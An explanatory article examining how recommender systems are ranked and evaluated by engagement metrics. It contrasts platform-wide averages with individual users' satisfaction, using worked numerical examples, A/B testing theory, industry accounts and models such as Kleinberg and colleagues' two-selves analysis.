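# Platform-average engagement metrics and individual user satisfaction in recommender systems

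## What recommender systems measure, and what an average leaves out

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, for each user. Amazon put the first widely known one online in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s. In 2021, YouTube reported in *On YouTube's recommendation system* that recommendations brought it more viewing than subscriptions or search did.

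Companies mostly train and judge recommender systems by engagement metrics, which measure what users do, such as how often they click, how long they watch, and whether they return the next day. A platform average is the mean of such a metric over all users or all views. Satisfaction is a user's own judgement of how good a recommendation or session was. A platform average can rise without individual users being more satisfied, because people sometimes click on and watch things they do not value, and because a mean can rise while the system serves many users badly.

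### From candidates to a ranked feed

X (formerly Twitter) is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. According to X (2026), the system first gathers candidate posts, drawing on recent posts from accounts the user follows and searching all remaining posts for those that resemble the user's past interests. It then filters out duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from authors the user has blocked.

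For each surviving post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions. Liking, replying, reposting, clicking and lingering are among them, and so are muting, blocking and reporting. The system then adds the probabilities up, each multiplied by a weight:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The system applies a correction that keeps one author from filling the feed, then sorts the posts by score and shows the highest-scoring ones.

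The probabilities come from data, but the company chooses the weights. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that in the formula Twitter released in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted half as much as a retweet. X published the weights it currently uses on 13 August 2026, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that copying a post's link now counts forty times as much as liking it.

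The choice of weights can change which post ranks higher. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a copied link has a weight of 40. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a copied link scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link scores 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24. The first post ranks higher, although the user is only half as likely to like it.

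In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes Facebook's ranking as a similar weighted sum and YouTube's as a prediction of how long the user will watch. According to the essay, nearly all these systems centre on engagement because it provides feedback on every item in the feed. A company may want advertising revenue or happy users who return, but neither goal provides feedback on the choice to show one post to one person at one moment.

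The predictions are still rough. By the essay's figures, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and TikTok users engage with a little over 5%. Narayanan concludes that the algorithms are accurate in the aggregate but imprecise for individual users.

### The measures

Click-through rate is the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the system showed it. Watch time is the time users spend watching, in total or per user. Retention is the share of users who come back within a set period, such as the next day.

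All three need live users. Researchers who have only a stored dataset usually hide some of each user's past choices, let the system rank a list, and check how high the hidden items appear. A common score is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). To compute it, they divide the relevance of the item at each rank i by log₂(i + 1), add up the results, and divide the total by the total for the best possible ordering. If only one item on the list is relevant, the score is 1 when that item is first, 0.63 when it is second and 0.29 when it is tenth. They then average the scores over users. Even a good score is weak evidence of satisfaction. One contributor to *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems* (Bauer, Said and Zangerle, 2024), a report on a research seminar, points out that accuracy measures may correlate only weakly with the quality users perceive.

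Companies settle most questions about a live system with an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares the results. The difference between the two groups' means estimates the average treatment effect. If user i would click Yᵢ(1) times under the new version and Yᵢ(0) times under the old one, the average treatment effect is the mean of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) over all users. The test can't measure that difference for any one user, because each user is in only one group. An average effect of +1 click per user could mean that everyone clicks once more, or that half the users click five more times and the other half three fewer times.

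### From ratings to watch time

The best-known early target was prediction error on ratings. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for a better algorithm. Entrants predicted how many stars a user would give a film, and the contest scored them by the typical size of their errors. Because a star rating expresses an opinion, this target was closer to satisfaction than the click counts that later became common on large platforms.

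Clicks are plentiful because users produce them without being asked, but a misleading picture can easily attract them. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced that the site would give more prominence to time watched, after previously choosing recommendations by the number of clicks videos received. The company likened the old method to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. In another post that year, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube admitted that its earlier design had rewarded videos for attracting clicks whether or not anyone stayed to watch. YouTube later disclosed that views fell by 20% immediately after it introduced watch time, but it kept the change.

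That was a real improvement on clicks, but it relied on an assumption that YouTube stated openly in its 2012 post: when viewers watch more, it "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". The 2021 account is more guarded. Its author, who had spent over a decade building the system, recalls staying up late watching random videos when a language lesson or a cooking tutorial would have been a better use of the time. By then, YouTube had added survey answers to its behavioural signals.

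### Two separate problems

The late-night viewer illustrates the proxy problem, which is that a user's behaviour is an imperfect sign of their satisfaction. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) gives some ordinary examples. A user may reply to a post out of anger, click on an item only to find out what it is, or watch an addictive video out of temptation. Some actions are better evidence of value than others, as an explicit like is than a click. A ranking formula can weight actions to reflect such differences, but how well it does so depends on how well the people who set the weights have guessed.

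A mean does not show how quality varies across users. In *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) argue that the usual practice treats users as interchangeable, and that an average score may not match any individual's experience.

Either problem can occur without the other. On a platform whose users are all alike, each might see 100 videos a day, click on ten, and afterwards think six of the ten were a waste of time. Every user's click-through rate is 10%, so the platform's average of 10% hides no differences between users, but it still overstates what each of them got out of the day. On another platform, people might click on exactly the items they go on to value. Clicks there are a perfect sign of satisfaction, but an average click-through rate of 6% could still come from half the users clicking at a rate of 12% and the other half never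 clicking.

Solving one problem can therefore leave the other in place. If a company replaces clicks with survey ratings and then reports the mean rating, it addresses the proxy problem but not the averaging problem. Breaking click-through rate down by user can identify people with very low rates, but the company still doesn't know whether the other users' clicks reflected satisfaction.

### A hundred users

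A hypothetical platform has 100 users, and a click always means satisfaction, so only averaging can go wrong. Twenty heavy users see 400 items each and click on 10% of them. Eighty light users see 25 items each and click on 2%. The company then tries a new ranker, which raises the heavy users' click rate to 11% and lowers the light users' to 1%.

| | Users | Items seen by each | Click rate, old ranker | Click rate, new ranker | Total clicks, old | Total clicks, new |
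|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 20 | 400 | 10% | 11% | 800 | 880 |
| Light users | 80 | 25 | 2% | 1% | 40 | 20 |
| Platform, all views pooled | 100 | 100 (mean) | 8.4% | 9.0% | 840 | 900 |

The platform's click-through rate rises from 8.4% to 9.0%, even though the rate halves for four in five users. If the company instead averages the users' individual rates, the result falls from (20 × 10% + 80 × 2%) / 100 = 3.6% under the old ranker to (20 × 11% + 80 × 1%) / 100 = 3.0% under the new one. This drop of 0.6 percentage points is as large as the gain in the platform-wide rate.

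The two figures differ because they weight users differently. The mean of users' rates gives every user a weight of 1%. The pooled rate is also a mean of users' rates, but it weights each user by their share of all views. A heavy user's weight is 400/10,000, or 4%, which is sixteen times a light user's 0.25%. Together, the twenty heavy users have 80% of the weight.

Both figures are valid, but it is a mistake to read the pooled rate as the mean of users' rates. The pooled rate is the probability that a randomly chosen view ends in a click, which matters to a company that sells advertising by the view. The mean of users' rates is the expected rate for a randomly chosen person, which makes it the better guide to how the system treats its users.

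An A/B test does not remove the ambiguity. If the outcome is clicks per user, the new ranker's average treatment effect is positive. The 20 heavy users gain four clicks each and the 80 light users lose a quarter of a click each, so the mean change is (20 × 4 − 80 × 0.25) / 100 = +0.6. If the outcome is each user's click rate, the average effect is negative. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the company still chooses which outcome to average.

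The loss is also hard to see in individual light users' records. With 25 views and a 2% chance of a click on each, about 60% of light users would record no clicks under the old ranker, and about 78% would record none under the new one. Most of their records would look the same before and after, with 25 views and no clicks. The change would be visible only in the group's total, which falls from 40 clicks to 20. The training data are also weighted toward heavy users. If every view counts as one training example, a fifth of the users supply four-fifths of the examples.

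Weighting by user corrects for activity, but the result is still a mean. A figure of 3.6% could describe the platform in the table or one where every user clicks at 3.6%. Ekstrand and colleagues give a case from data on film ratings, where they compared an older algorithm with a proposed replacement on 1,500 test users, each counting once. Their measure, like NDCG, gives more credit to relevant items near the top of the list. The replacement raised the mean score from 0.057 to 0.061 and the median from 0.012 to 0.021. About 30% of the users nevertheless got worse recommendations from it. (The rise in the mean was small enough that chance might explain it, with a p-value of 0.071.)

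People who have left drop out of both averages. Suppose half of the light users, forty people, leave after the new ranker arrives and everyone else carries on as before. The remaining sixty users see 9,000 items and click on 890, so the pooled rate rises again, from 9.0% to 9.9%. The mean of users' rates also rises, from 3.0% to 4.3%, which is higher than it was before the company changed anything, even though no one's recommendations have improved. The company can avoid this misleading rise by counting everyone who was there at the start and giving those who left a rate of zero, which lowers the mean to 2.6%. Retention, which would be 60% here, would also show the loss because it counts each person once, however little they watched.

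## The case for trusting engagement averages

In February 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to defend engagement metrics at a trial over social media addiction. According to Education Week (2026), he testified that it was a "basic assumption" that people use a product more when it is valuable to them. Daily Journal reports that he called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable. The opposing lawyer showed the jury internal milestones in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) describes a 2015 email, also produced by the lawyer, in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by 12% the following year. Zuckerberg replied that Meta had since dropped such goals and turned to "utility".

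Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in giving that answer. Economists and engineers have argued more carefully for the same assumption, and their argument does not depend on anyone's good faith.

### Time as a price

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what a person's choices suggest they want. A choice is good evidence when the person gives something up to make it, and users of a free feed give up time. Matthew Gentzkow and co-authors note that by 2016 the average user spent 50 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. If someone values an hour of their next-best activity at $12, they will freely spend those 50 minutes only if they expect at least $10 of value in return. When a new ranker leads the same person to give up more time from other activities, the feed has presumably become worth more to them.

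A survey answer takes almost no effort and doesn't commit the person to anything. People can say they want documentaries and then watch comedies every evening, and on this view what they watch is better evidence of what they want. Behavioural data also comes from nearly every user, including the many who would never fill in a questionnaire.

Engagement and users' stated preferences sometimes agree where outsiders expect a conflict. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Tom Cunningham draws on his experience as an economist at social media companies to report that platforms have often asked users directly about nudity, bad language and partisan posts, which attract a lot of engagement. The results were mixed, but users often expressed fairly positive attitudes to material that the companies considered a problem.

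### Dissatisfied people leave

Defenders of engagement metrics accept that clicks can be misleading over a day or a week, but argue that users who are repeatedly disappointed will eventually stop coming back. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, the researcher Jonathan Stray said that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention, and that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it.

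Retention also gives a company a financial reason to correct a bad short-run metric. Suppose an average user clicks 100 times a week and has a 98% chance of returning each week. That user stays for 1/0.02 = 50 weeks on average and clicks 5,000 times. A new ranker that favours misleading headlines raises clicks to 110 a week but lowers the chance of returning to 97.5%. The average stay falls to 40 weeks and total clicks fall to 4,400, because the half-point drop in retention outweighs the 10% gain in weekly clicks.

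Cunningham's account of company priorities fits this arithmetic. He writes that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, but senior managers care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement for a small increase in retention. He concedes that the posts with the most engagement are often clickbait, spam or scams. Platforms found that they could raise retention further by adding predictions of quality to predictions of engagement. YouTube made a similar correction when it moved from clicks to watch time.

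### Many signals in one score

The largest platforms no longer rank content just to maximise clicks, though critics often describe engagement ranking that way. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a system that chooses short videos by giving each one a single score based on many predictions, as X's system does. The stated aim is to show people content they will find "most relevant and valuable".

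Meta lists ten of the significant predictions. They include how long the user will watch, whether they will finish the video, and whether they will continue to the next one. The system also predicts likes and clicks, and whether the user will skip the video, leave right after clicking on it, hide it, or ask to see less of the same kind. A video with a misleading thumbnail might do well on predicted clicks but badly on several of the other predictions.

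This is a reasonable but partial answer to the charge of crudeness. Eight of the ten predictions are still about watching, clicking or liking. The other two, hiding a video and asking for less of it, directly express displeasure, but a mildly bored user may never do either. Meta also doesn't give the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much a predicted hide counts against a predicted long watch.

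### What a mean can do

The statistical argument for averages is separate from the argument about behaviour, and would apply equally to survey scores. A company deciding whether to launch a new ranker wants to know its total effect. That total is the sum of the changes in all N users:

Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)] = N × average treatment effect

If a ranker adds an average of 0.2 minutes per user per day on a platform with 500 million users, it adds 100 million minutes a day in total. Multiplying the median change by the number of users would not give that total.

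An A/B test can estimate the mean change even though nobody is in both groups. It can't in general estimate the median change, because the difference between the two groups' medians may not equal the median change.

The estimate also has a known standard error, √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of users in the two groups and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations. If daily use has a standard deviation of 40 minutes and each group has a million people, the standard error is 0.057 minutes, which gives a 95% margin of about seven seconds either way. If only one person in a thousand supplied data, as might happen with a survey, the margin would be about three and a half minutes, or 32 times as wide. The larger test would also easily detect the fall in retention from 98% to 97.5%, which is more than twenty times its standard error.

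Multiplying by the number of users works only if one person's behaviour doesn't depend on which version other people have. This condition often fails on social networks. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (2023), squidgetx, a former employee of a social media company, recalls an internal report that presented ranking as provably good. The company had turned ranking off for a small portion of users for a few weeks, and those users spent less time on the platform and scrolled past more stories. But the people who wrote the posts they saw were still on a platform with ranking. If ranking disappeared for everybody, people might post different things, and the test could not have detected that.

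Engineers have partial remedies, such as tests that switch whole countries to a new version, or that divide the social network into balanced clusters so that most of a person's contacts are in the same group. An Instagram talk at @Scale, an engineering conference series, covered both.

### Ranked and chronological feeds

A chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, is the usual benchmark for ranking. Instagram used one until 2016, by which time the average user saw only 30% of the posts from accounts they followed. The engineer who led the switch to ranking describes it in Future, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Ranking was meant to make that 30% the most interesting posts instead of the most recent. For several years, Instagram compared users who had the ranked feed with a small random group who kept the old one.

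The engineer considers the results an overwhelming success. Interaction with the app rose significantly, but users' reported quality of experience did not change significantly. Ranking may have had no effect on satisfaction, or too few people may have answered the survey to show a modest gain. Either way, the increase in interaction is much better established than any gain in satisfaction.

Outside researchers later ran a similar comparison with Meta during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. Time spent fell by about 21% on Facebook and 11% on Instagram. The chronological feeds were not clearly healthier, since users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, though less uncivil content on Facebook.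 Their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly over three months.

Time spent could have fallen because ranking makes a feed better or because it makes a feed harder to put down, and time alone can't show which. Like other small tests, the study could not capture how ranking changes what people post, a limitation that *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking, points out. The products have also changed. Facebook now recommends many videos from creators whom users do not follow, which a chronological feed of followed accounts would leave out.

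Even some critics of engagement ranking accept part of the platforms' case. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which argues for designs that serve users' long-term interests, acknowledges that chronological feeds can make users' experience worse.

### What people say they prefer

Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to want a feed without an algorithm but engage less when they get one, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*. Americans do say they prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones, by 46% to 26% in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* (2026). The heaviest users of social media, however, preferred the algorithm by 44% to 38%.

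An average weighted by use therefore gives extra weight to the people who like ranking most. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. YouGov separately classes 28% of US social media users as heavy users, who spend at least two hours a day on social media. If those are also the heaviest users in the poll, everyone else must prefer chronological feeds by about 49% to 19%. If heavy users average three hours a day and the rest half an hour, heavy users account for 70% of all time spent, and weighting the answers by time cuts the chronological lead from 20 points to about 5. The lead would disappear only if heavy users accounted for about 83% of the time.

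Defenders of engagement metrics can argue that heavy users know the product best, and that their preferences should count for more because they see more of what the system recommends. But their poll answers don't show why they differ from lighter users. People who like ranked feeds may use social media more, or people who use it a lot may come to like what they are used to. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) gives the second explanation, and adds that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age.

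Age could explain much of the pattern. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of 1,156 adults, people under 30 preferred algorithmic display by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological display by 57% to 16%. Among those under 30, 43% said they spent at least five hours a day on social media, compared with 13% of older adults. Support for algorithms among the under-30s had risen from 38% in March 2023. Growing habit and improving algorithms could explain that rise equally well.

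Better evidence may come from Australia. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that the country's parliament passed online safety laws in November that include an algorithm feature. The laws followed a campaign to let users decide whether to have a recommendation feed. Unlike people answering a poll, users who make that decision will have to use the feed they pick. The default will still matter, since many users never change a setting.

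### What the argument assumes

Time spent on a service indicates its value only if people choose deliberately how to spend that time. A 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,505 US adults, reported in Aaj News' *Most Americans back tougher social media rules, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*, found that 70% called their time on social media fun, but 52% said they spent too much time on it every day. Someone can give both answers if they enjoy the first half hour and regret the last ten minutes. The service is then valuable overall, but an extra minute is worth nothing or less. This is a problem for A/B tests of time spent, because they measure those extra minutes.

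Zuckerberg has rejected the stronger charge that Meta's products are addictive. When a lawyer in a New Mexico case told him that users had repeatedly called them addictive, he said people sometimes use the word colloquially (Fortune, 2026). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a company that sincerely wants its users to be happy is mistaken to infer what they want from their behaviour, because people's preferences can be inconsistent.

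The retention argument also assumes that leaving is easy. People whose friends, customers or local groups are all on one platform would lose those connections by quitting, so they may put up with poor recommendations for years. Random assignment helps because both groups in a test face the same obstacles to leaving. But only people already close to leaving will quit in response to a change, so it can make the feed worse for everyone else without affecting retention much.

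Finally, adding up users' gains and losses treats a minute gained by one person as making up for a minute lost by another. The best defence of this is that companies make many changes, so a user who loses from one can gain from the next. According to Future, a ranking team may have thousands of experiments running at once.

Suppose the effects of each change on some measure of value are normally distributed across users, with a mean of +0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that effects on a given user are independent from one change to the next. A single change then leaves 46% of users worse off. After 100 changes, the average user has gained 10, with a standard deviation of 10, and 16% are worse off than at the start. After 400 changes, about 2% are worse off. A company that kept approving changes based only on their average effect would eventually benefit almost everyone.

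The result depends heavily on each change affecting a user independently of the others. If the same people tend to lose each time, perhaps because their tastes differ from those of most users, their losses accumulate. Someone who loses 0.1 on average from each change will be down by about 40 after 400 changes, while the platform's average will have risen by 40.

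## The case that behaviour misstates what a user wants

The argument for engagement metrics gives more weight to what people do than to what they say. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) object to this in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*. They use "behaviorism" to mean three habits in the field: preferring clicks to ratings, testing systems by measuring activity instead of asking users about their experience, and ignoring what people say when it conflicts with what they do.

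Neil Hunt of Netflix gave a clear example in a 2014 conference talk. Netflix relied mainly on whether people watched films and shows. That measure rises when someone finds a series they love, and just as much when someone can't stop watching and neglects the rest of their life.

Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possible explanations when a user says one thing and does another. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case the system should ignore what they say and learn from what they do. Or the user may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case a system that learns from past behaviour will reinforce what the user wants to stop. Someone who asks for documentaries but watches comedies every evening could fit either explanation, and their viewing history would look the same in both cases.

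Ekstrand and Willemsen concede that behavioural data usually produces better recommendations. They focus on exceptions, such as helping people eat more healthily, use less energy, or cut down on posts they read only to get angry. In these cases, accurately predicting the user's next choice is the wrong aim. One energy-saving recommender instead orders measures by difficulty, from switching off lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and suggests those that suit the user's ability.

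The essay argues from examples but doesn't explain how a company that wants its users to be happy could make them less happy while its engagement figures improve. Kleinberg and colleagues provide a mechanism.

### A model with two selves

"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. The company in the paper's model is like a well-meaning host. It cares only about its users' happiness, so greed can't explain what goes wrong, but it can observe only how long people stay.

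The user goes through a stream of items one at a time and has two selves. System 2 is reflective and thinks ahead. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value System 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.
- W is the value System 2 would get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that System 2 still wants more. With probability 1 − q it is done, and later items are worth nothing to it.
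- p is the probability that an item appeals to System 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The authors call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, System 2 wants to be there. Since it has a 1 − q chance of being done after each item, this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase System 2 has had enough, but the user leaves only when an item fails to appeal to System 1. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, the value of the lost time. Adding the phases together gives:

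expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means value to System 2, which also decides whether to start a session. It anticipates both phases, and the user stays away if the expected net utility is negative.

If p is 0, the second term disappears from both formulas, and net utility is (v − W) times the session's length. As long as v and W stay the same, longer sessions then mean happier users, so revealed preference is a sound assumption about people who leave when they have had enough. If p is above 0, the second term lengthens the session but lowers its utility.

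The table shows what happens as p rises when W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9.

| p | Items System 2 wants | Further items | Expected length | Expected net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The sessions in the last row would never happen, because the user would stay away. A company that gradually increased the moreishness of its content would see sessions grow from 10 items to 15 before the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, engagement always peaks where utility is zero. While utility is positive, a small increase in moreishness always lengthens the session, so a company that follows session length has no reason to stop earlier.

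The company also can't tell from session length whether a change helped users. Suppose p is 0.5, so sessions last 11 items and utility is 4. A new ranker then lengthens sessions to 14 items. If it did this by raising p to 0.8, utility has fallen to 1. If it instead raised q to about 0.92, so that System 2 wants 13 items rather than 10, utility has risen to 5.5. An A/B test would show a gain of three items in both cases, and a larger test would only estimate that gain more precisely.

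*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) applies similar reasoning to current systems. It argues that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially when the signals are very numerous, so algorithms learn more about what people react to than about what they would choose on reflection.

### When engagement and utility rise together

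Companies choose content by features such as topic, length and format, and can adjust p, q and v only through those choices. Each choice brings its own combination of the three, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations a "content manifold". Mixing two sources gives a weighted average of their parameters, so a feed drawn equally from a source with p = 0.2 and one with p = 0.8 has p = 0.5.

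Whether pursuing engagement leads the company to a good feed depends on the available content. If the company can lengthen sessions only by raising v and q, pursuing engagement also serves the user. If it can do so only by raising p, the user ends up with zero utility. Many cases probably lie in between, because content that appeals to impulse is often more enjoyable on reflection too.

Suppose that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, while W stays at 1 and q at 0.9. Net utility is then 5 + 4p − p/(1 − p), which rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero when p is just under 0.9. Sessions lengthen throughout, from 10 items at p = 0 to 11 at p = 0.5 and nearly 19 when net utility reaches zero. A company that started at p = 0 would therefore be right to lengthen sessions only up to 11 items.

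Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the feed with the most engagement can be worse for the user than the best feed in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold System 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen without impulsiveness. Suppose five brisk tutorial videos, each worth 2, teach someone what they came to learn. If the time each video takes would otherwise be worth 1 to them (W = 1), the net utility is 5. Ten slower videos worth 1.3 each that teach the same thing give a net utility of only 3, although the user watches twice as many.

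They also show when engagement is a safe guide, which is when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. If p never exceeds α, and v always lies within β of some typical value v₀, then the utility lost by maximising engagement is at most

2β × (expected length of the best session) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With v₀ = 1.5, β = 0.01, a best session of ten items and α = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.28, which is small compared with a utility of about 5. With α = 0.8, the limit on the loss is above 6 and guarantees nothing. A company can't check these conditions using session lengths alone, because it can't infer p or v from them.

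The same difficulty affects the choice of how many recommendations to show at once. In an extension of the model, the user picks from several recommendations, any of which may appeal to System 1. If each does so with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one does is 20% for a single recommendation, 67% for five and 89% for ten. A longer list also gives System 2 better options, so some increase is worthwhile. But a company that sets the number by session length will usually show more than is best for the user. Exceptions occur because users who fear getting stuck may become choosier and leave sooner.

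None of this shows how often engagement and utility diverge in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues chose their parameters for illustration, and measuring how moreish a real feed is requires field evidence.

### Popular and niche items

Behaviour can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse. Choosing an item shows that it was better than the alternatives, but not by how much. This matters most when a few users would get far more value from something the system rarely shows them.

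In a model of this problem, a recommender system shows the user two items at each visit, and the user takes the better one or does something else. Popular items have moderate value for everyone, while niche items have high value for a small share of users and little for the rest. The system can identify those niche users only by showing niche items and observing what people choose.

In an invented example, 5% of users are fans of a niche genre. If the system shows two popular items, every user watches something on 90% of days. If it replaces one of them with a niche item, fans watch on 97% of days and everyone else watches on 85%. A popular item is worth 2 to anyone who watches it. A niche item is worth 10 to a fan, who always prefers it to a popular one. Other users ignore the niche item.

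If a system always shows two popular items, each user watches on 90 of 100 days and gets a value of 180. Suppose the system instead shows everyone the mixed pair for the first ten days, then keeps showing it to those who chose the niche item and returns the rest to popular items. Fans of the niche item watch on 97 days and get a value of 970, while the others watch on 89.5 days and get 179. Averaged over all users, viewing falls from 90 days to 89.9, while value rises from 180 to about 219.

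A company that maximised viewing over those 100 days would not run the trial, because it slightly reduces most users' viewing and can't add much to that of fans, who were already watching on 90% of days. The value fans get increases more than fivefold, but engagement metrics measure only their viewing, which rises by less than a tenth.

Like the trial, a heuristic called PEAR starts with a mixture of popular and niche items and then adapts to what the user chooses. In the example, the trial brings both viewing and value within about half a percent of what the company could achieve if it knew everyone's taste from the start. The loss is this small because people who don't want the niche item can still choose the popular one. If the system could show only one item at a time, a niche item would leave most people with nothing they wanted to watch, and the loss over ten days of trial would be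 far larger.

The mistake comes partly from impatience. After about 136 days, the extra viewing by fans would make up for the viewing lost during the trial, so a company that looked further ahead would run the trial for engagement alone. But patience helps only because fans watch more when they get what they love. If they would watch popular items on 97% of days anyway, the company would never recover the lost viewing, however long it waited, and fans would still miss most of the value they could have had.

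### Whether the reflective self is the right judge

Kleinberg and colleagues treat System 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences, and System 1 as something that gets in the way. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise behavioural economists who take a similar view. They say these economists imagine a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and assume without argument that the inner agent knows what is good for the person.

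In one experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. The choices seem inconsistent, since the time of choosing is no reason to want a different snack next week. But the inconsistency doesn't show which snack people really want, because hunger may make the Mars bar look too good, or a full stomach may make it look worse than it is.

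Asking people how satisfied they are may not settle what they want. Infante and colleagues point out that people's judgements of their own happiness also vary with whatever has their attention at the time. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying one supplier more for the same energy that another sells for less. Price gives an independent ranking of the options in that case, but no such ranking exists for a comedy and a documentary.

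*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the general approach without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's preferences should fit together. This answers the objection that the approach relies on bad psychology, but it may not determine what to recommend. Someone could watch either comedies or documentaries every night without regret and be equally coherent.

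In the two-selves model, the disagreement is about how much the second phase of a session is worth. Kleinberg and colleagues give the items in that phase no value. If each item instead gives a pleasure worth 0.6 that ought to count, its net value is −0.4 instead of −1. The 19-item session at p = 0.9 is then worth 5 − 9 × 0.4 = 1.4 instead of −4. If the pleasure is worth more than 1, longer sessions are better. How much the pleasure should count is a value judgement that can't be settled by looking at session length.

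In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) model each item as having some "enrichment", which is what the user really wants to get from it, and some "temptation", which is its immediate appeal. This model doesn't commit them to a theory of inner selves. They suggest that a platform could let users choose at the outset between a system that maximises enrichment and one that maximises engagement, and they expect users always to choose the first. But that prediction assumes that the reflective self makes the choice, and a tired user late at night might choose differently.

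Their work also shows why a company can't serve the reflective self just by recommending worthy things. One of the three researchers once rented the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned the DVD unwatched four months later. In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, they compared several ways of ranking items. When the alternatives outside the platform were more tempting and less enriching than its items, ranking by predicted clicks gave users more enrichment than ranking by enrichment alone, because the clickable items kept people away from something worse, such as online gambling. When the platform was the worse option, click-based ranking did harm by keeping people from better activities, such as studying for an exam.

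Anwar and colleagues had the best results with a system that also considers what the user would otherwise do. It recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for the chance that the user ignores it. All the evidence comes from simulations, and even the test that used real film ratings relied on simulated clicks. Still, the results suggest that even a company devoted to users' considered preferences has to predict their behaviour, because users don't benefit from recommendations they ignore.

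### Whether return visits solve the problem

Defenders of engagement metrics can reply that companies should optimise for retention. The two-selves model partly supports this, since System 2 decides whether to visit. But the user in the table visits every day until p passes 5/6 and then never again, so the company would see no drop in retention until it had already lost the user.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the signal improves when people differ in W, because those with better things to do leave first. They advise companies to track the number of users and total use as well as session length. How much this helps depends on people's alternatives. Suppose again that v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and that the company raises p from 0 to 5/6, which lengthens sessions from 10 items to 15.

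If W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 across users, half of them leave and total use falls by a quarter, so a company tracking total use would see that something was wrong. If W is spread evenly between only 0.5 and 1, everyone stays and total use rises by half, but mean net utility drops from 7.5 to 3.75. Retention therefore protects users when enough of them have a better alternative, but can fail completely when they don't.

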